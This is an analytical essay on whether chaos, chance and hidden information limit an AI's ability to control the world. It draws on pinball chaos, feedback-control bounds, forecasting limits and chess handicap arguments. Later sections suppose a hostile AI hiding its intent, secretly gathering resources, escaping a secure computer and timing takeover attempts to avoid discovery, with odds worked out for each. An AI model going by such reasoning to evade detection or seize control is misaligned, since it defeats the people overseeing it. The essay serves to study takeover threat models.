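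## Whether chance and hidden information limit what an AI could control

Several writers argue that chance and hidden information put a low limit on what even an extremely capable AI could control. Much of the dispute is about whether limits on prediction are also limits on control, in the sense of bringing about the outcome one aims at. Control doesn't always depend on prediction. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather.

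### Chaos and pinball

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast this happens in an idealized pinball machine, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. Two paths that start a tiny distance d apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in different directions. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R = 5 times as far apart. After N bounces,

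uncertainty ≥ 5^N × d.

If the ball's initial position is uncertain by the width of an atom, the uncertainty grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Improving the measurement from a tenth of a millimeter to the width of an atom makes it a million times more precise but extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement. Heninger concludes that chaos sets a limit on skill that more intelligence can't raise.

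Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people can be close to the best possible performance either because a task is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no one could do it well. Chaos creates hard tasks like these. They think it probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos in the brain affects behavior, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't.

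AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a plan that chaos would rule out. In this plan, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI's victory. No intelligence could foresee every event in the chain, because some would depend on chaotic systems.

The writer Gwern replied that predicting a ball is different from being skilled at moving one, and that a capable agent avoids chaos or removes it. Heninger's calculation describes a ball that nobody touches after the launch. In real pinball, as Heninger also says, professionals catch the ball with a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. They avoid the parts of the board where it moves chaotically. So we can't infer from the 12-bounce limit how many points a player can score.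 Someone who cared only about the score could also open the machine or drag the ball with a magnet.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan either. To show that chaos limits an AI without also ruling out further human progress, the argument would have to establish that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world and that the remaining chaos can't be worked around.

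But chaos is easier to avoid for some goals than for others. A couple who want to stay dry at their wedding can rent a hall, while a farmer who needs rain in a particular week depends on the weather. Similarly, an AI that wanted money could choose among many predictable ways to earn it, but one that needed a particular candidate to win a close election would depend on voters, who are hard to predict. Heninger's argument rules out some plans, but it doesn't show that an AI would need them to reach its goals.

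### Steering by feedback

An agent that can't avoid chaos may still not need to predict far ahead, because it can observe what happens and correct its course. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much an observation can help. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X as entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely states has 3. Open-loop control acts without looking at the system, while closed-loop control looks first. If C stands for the controller, the bound is

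ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy the controller removes when it can observe the system, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing. I(X;C) is the information it gains about the state by observing. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that wants it on can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look first, either choice leaves the switch on half the time, so ΔH_open is zero. One accurate look provides 1 bit of information, which removes all the uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, a look provides only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up on 90% of the time, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Thinking longer about the same reading can't improve this, but a better sensor or a second reading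 can.

Some actions work without any observation. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the example of a hand brake, which acts the same way whatever the car is doing. Gwern's magnet could work like this too. If it pulls the ball to the same spot from anywhere on the board, the player doesn't need to know where the ball was.

When every available action lets uncertainty grow, the controller needs information about the system to keep it in place. Touchette and Lloyd show that if uncertainty grows by a factor of 2^λ at each step, the controller needs at least λ bits per step. In Heninger's pinball machine, uncertainty grows by a factor of at least 5 at each bounce, so the controller needs at least log2 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce.

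If the growth factor is exactly 5, a player who can nudge the ball at every bounce must measure its position to within 0.2 mm each time to keep it within 1 mm of a chosen path. A good camera could do this. A player who controlled only the launch would need about 232 bits of information at the start to be as accurate after 100 bounces, far more than quantum mechanics allows. A player with feedback gathers the same 232 bits a few at a time and can continue past 100 bounces.

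Delay makes control much harder. If a correction takes effect three bounces after the measurement, the measurement has to be accurate to 0.008 mm instead of 0.2 mm. A fast controller can therefore use a cruder sensor, which fits Gwern's point that speed can make up for poor prediction.

Researchers have used the same approach on real chaotic systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies it to turbulent flow along a wall, using sensors and actuators to reduce drag. This doesn't require a long-range forecast of every eddy. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day.

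The bound covers a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that physicists have found analogous results for repeated feedback. The bound is also only an upper limit. Touchette and Lloyd point out that an agent must limit a system's entropy to control it, but that limiting entropy isn't enough. For example, an AI could know exactly where a hurricane is but lack the energy to move it.

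People are harder to steer than pinballs because they can hide what they know, change their plans when they notice someone influencing them, and randomize their choices. Concealment lowers I(X;C) in the bound, and a change of plan adds uncertainty after the observation. A smarter agent may choose better observations and learn more from each one, but it is still limited to the information it has.

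### Strategy over years

Feedback is least useful when the results of a decision take years to appear. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would have a large advantage in long-term strategy, even assuming someone could build one that plans years ahead. They do accept that AI systems will surpass people at many technical tasks, including software engineering and hacking.

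Sophisticated forecasts are much more accurate than simple ones at short range. Both get worse further ahead, until neither is better than a rule of thumb such as the average weather for the season. Barak and Edelman therefore expect greater intelligence to help a planner much more over days or weeks than over decades.

Barak and Edelman support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading large organizations, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

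Barak and Edelman also think that a hostile AI with long-term plans would face people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine a competition between two companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The advisers can explain each suggestion in terms of a measurable result, such as a larger market share. The AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy as hard to explain as a queen sacrifice in chess, which works only because the player has an answer to every possible reply. Barak and Edelman doubt that such elaborate strategies work in an unpredictable world, or that a company's board would trust one blindly.

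Training is another obstacle. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts reach the end, so the system rarely gets a useful signal about what works. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a system acting in the real world can't go back. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Better training methods could weaken this objection, though they wouldn't make the world more predictable.

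AI Impacts agrees that the AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. Good rules of thumb are hard to discover, and many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable. The Swedish scores could also reflect companies accepting somewhat less intelligence in return for charisma. The scores compare people only with other people, so a difference of a third of a standard deviation between doctors and executives is weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

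A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that they would have to rule out every long-term strategy, since an AI needs only one that works. Another denies that scientists and engineers work mainly toward short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and a good software engineer plans a program's structure well ahead.

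Long-term success may not require long-term forecasts, because small advantages can compound. A company with a ten-year plan can revise it every week. If its decisions make it grow 0.1% faster each week than a rival that starts at the same size, it will be 68% larger after ten years. But this assumes the rival doesn't catch up, and a human executive with good AI advisers could copy many of the better decisions.

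### Tasks with little room for improvement

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. They expect it to be far ahead of people at relatively few tasks. They think that chance causes most of the remaining error in forecasting and persuasion, and that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at these tasks than people who use AI.

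In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the same work, Narayanan separates limits on computation from intrinsic limits and limits on knowledge. Chess was hard for people mainly because it takes so much calculation, which computers could provide, but Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. More calculation can't remove chance from an event or supply a fact nobody has recorded.

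*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that people often mistake their own limits for limits of the task. For example, protein structure predictions had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90%. The reply also disputes the comparison with people who use AI. Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a chess engine together could beat the engine alone, but according to the reply, the human had stopped being useful by about 2013.

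Neither example settles the question for forecasting. AlphaFold predicts structures that already exist, and researchers could check its answers in the laboratory, whereas the result of next year's election may depend on events that haven't happened yet. In chess, the engine sees everything its human partner sees, but a diplomat or a manager may know things that no one has written down.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. This is evidence that AI persuasion isn't capped at the level of the people in that study. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to do something that harms them, and the study didn't test whether the AI would beat a person who also had an AI's help.

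In forecasting, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best humans by mid-2026, sooner than predicted in the reply. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since matching humans isn't a meaningful lead. It also fits the opposite view, since a system that keeps improving must at some point reach human level. If scores on comparable questions stop improving near that level even as the systems get better data and more computing power, the case for a nearby limit will be much stronger.

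Sotala argues more generally, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, that the limits on prediction needn't be close to human ability. He cites a 1992 study by Shanteau that sorted professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback, since weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People can therefore perform badly at a task because they had no good way to learn it, even if doing it well is possible. An AI would also have trouble learning from scarce feedback, although it could combine the records of many more cases than one person sees in a career.

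### When resources beat skill

An AI with more skill than its opponent could still lose if the opponent had more money, weapons or allies. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a much smarter AI to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. The amateur can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. titotal replies that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish would be certain to win even without its queen, but it lost nine of ten such games.

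Humans could have an advantage much larger than an extra queen in chess. If people discovered an AI early, it would still need them for electricity and computers, and it might face the world's combined armed forces. titotal argues that it would be hard to defeat missiles through intelligence alone.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also uses chess to argue that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. AlphaZero far outplays any human, but it mostly rediscovered known openings and principles rather than finding secret shortcuts to winning. The essay estimates that playing without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's strength from about 3500 Elo to 1500, so a grandmaster would easily beat it. That estimate looks too low for an engine trained to play at a handicap, given how well Leela does in blitz without its queen. The broader argument still holds,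 because any engine would lose to a grandmaster if its handicap were large enough.

The strongest reply, made by a reader of titotal's essay, is that an AI in a weak position wouldn't announce itself, and that detecting its deception would itself be a contest of intelligence. In the chess game, by contrast, both players know from the start that Stockfish's queen is missing. titotal agrees that secret information favors the more intelligent side and adds that new technology and defections do too. Unlike a chess queen, an employee or an ally can change sides. An AI that started with few resources could try to acquire more before anyone realized there was a conflict.

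Another reply is that the real world allows moves that no rulebook lists. A reader of the chess essay suggests comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. Each offers a richer choice of strategies than the one before, so a program can find more that people have missed, and the real world is richer still. The trend isn't clear, though, because professional Go players probably need only two or three extra stones to have a chance against the best programs. People can also act outside any rulebook by cutting off the power, changing a law or agreeing to work together against the AI.

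Hiding is also risky when it takes many steps. If each step in secretly acquiring resources has a 2% chance of alerting someone, an AI gets through 100 steps unnoticed only 13% of the time. A more capable AI could lower the risk per step, but it couldn't be sure it had gone unnoticed, because the people watching might hide what they know too.

### One contest, a chain or a long series

How much an edge helps depends on what the agent has to win. Ataraxos scored 85% against the leading Stratego player, and a similar program scored 67% against him at Barrage, a shorter version of the game. The table uses each score as the chance of winning one contest, with contests assumed to be independent. The scores are convenient examples, not estimates of an AI's chances outside games.

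| Chance of winning one contest | All five of five | At least three of five | At least one of five | Most of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 67% | 13.5% | 80% | 99.6% | more than 99.9% |
| 85% | 44% | 97% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

An agent that wins 67% of contests is almost certain to win most of 101 contests, but it will probably fail if its plan requires five wins in a row. Even if it wins 85% of contests, such a plan fails more often than it works. To complete the plan 90% of the time, the agent would have to win each contest about 98% of the time.

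However, the stronger agent's relative advantage grows when it must win several contests in a row. An agent that wins 67% of its contests is only 1.34 times as likely to win a single contest as one that wins 50%, but more than four times as likely to win five in a row. If many agents try the same difficult plan, the few that succeed will tend to be the capable ones, although most capable agents will fail too.

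Being able to retry failed steps makes a plan much more likely to succeed. If an agent with a 67% chance per contest can try each of the five steps twice, it completes the plan 56% of the time instead of 13.5%. With three tries per step, it succeeds 83% of the time. A plan with many uncertain steps can therefore be quite reliable if failures do little harm and the agent has alternatives at each step.

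These figures change when the outcomes depend on a common cause. Suppose an agent's methods rely on an assumption about how people behave that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The agent wins 94% of contests if the assumption is right and 40% if it's wrong, so the average is still 67%. But the chance of winning all five rises to 37%, because the wins tend to come together. The chance of winning most of 101 contests falls from more than 99.9% to about 51%, because the agent usually loses a long series if the assumption is wrong. Correlation therefore helps a plan that needs every step to work but makes repetition a much less reliable way to gain control.

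An exploitable weakness has a similar effect. Once opponents knew about KataGo's blind spot, playing more games wouldn't have improved its average result unless it had also learned from its losses.

An agent can make its edge dependable by dividing its risk, but irreversible losses can prevent this. An agent with a 67% chance of winning each even-money bet will probably lose everything if it stakes all its money on each of five bets. If it stakes 34% of its money each time instead, the total grows by about 6% per bet on average in the long run, assuming the odds stay the same. A military coup or an attempt to escape from a secure computer may not allow the risk to be divided this way, because failure could end all later attempts.

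An AI opponent may face irreversible losses too. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over a vital system at each attempt, and failing has no consequences for it. It then has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If each failure instead carries a 10% chance that people discover the AI and stop it for good, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 34%, even with unlimited attempts. If half of its failures lead to discovery, that chance falls below 10%. The AI is equally skilled in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens after it fails.

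An agent outside a game can also often choose when to act. Suppose its chance of success is 94% in good months and 40% in bad ones, and that both kinds are equally common. If it acts in five months chosen at random, it has a 13.5% chance of succeeding every time. If it can recognize the good months and wait for them, that chance rises to 73%. Knowing when to act helps it more than raising its skill to a steady 85% chance of success, which would give it a 44% chance of succeeding all five times.

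Waiting is risky for the agent if people can catch it or strengthen their defenses in the meantime. With a 5% chance each month that someone stops it, the patient agent's success rate falls from 73% to about 44%. Its human opponents may also be able to choose when to act, and they might act early because waiting favors the AI.

### Which features of games carry over

The basic effects of chance and hidden information are the same in games and outside them, and a fixed strategy still gives opponents something to study. But the conditions in which programs showed their edge are often missing elsewhere:

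| Feature | In most of the games | Outside games | Likely effect on an AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | The rules list them all | Agents can invent new ones | Larger if the AI is more inventive |
| Starting resources | Roughly equal | Often very unequal | Smaller while people hold most of them |
| Practice | Millions of cheap repetitions | Few, slow and costly attempts | Smaller |
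| Information | The rules fix what players can see | Agents can gather, buy or steal it | Larger for the side that does this better |
| Sides | Fixed for the whole game | People can join forces or defect | Could go either way |
| New contests | Start afresh | Earlier gains and losses carry over | Larger after early wins, smaller after early losses |

Several of these differences can matter at once. An AI might find a move that nobody has considered, but it would never have practiced that move. It would have to rely on a simulation, which could be wrong in the same way every time, or on experiments, which take time and might attract attention. The chess essay gives the example of asking a superintelligent AI to invent a fusion power plant. Its author doesn't expect a perfect design after a moment's thought. The AI would probably start from known ways of confining a plasma, run imperfect simulations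 and then choose experiments to find what they had missed. It might need fewer experiments than people do, but someone would still have to build the equipment and wait for the results.
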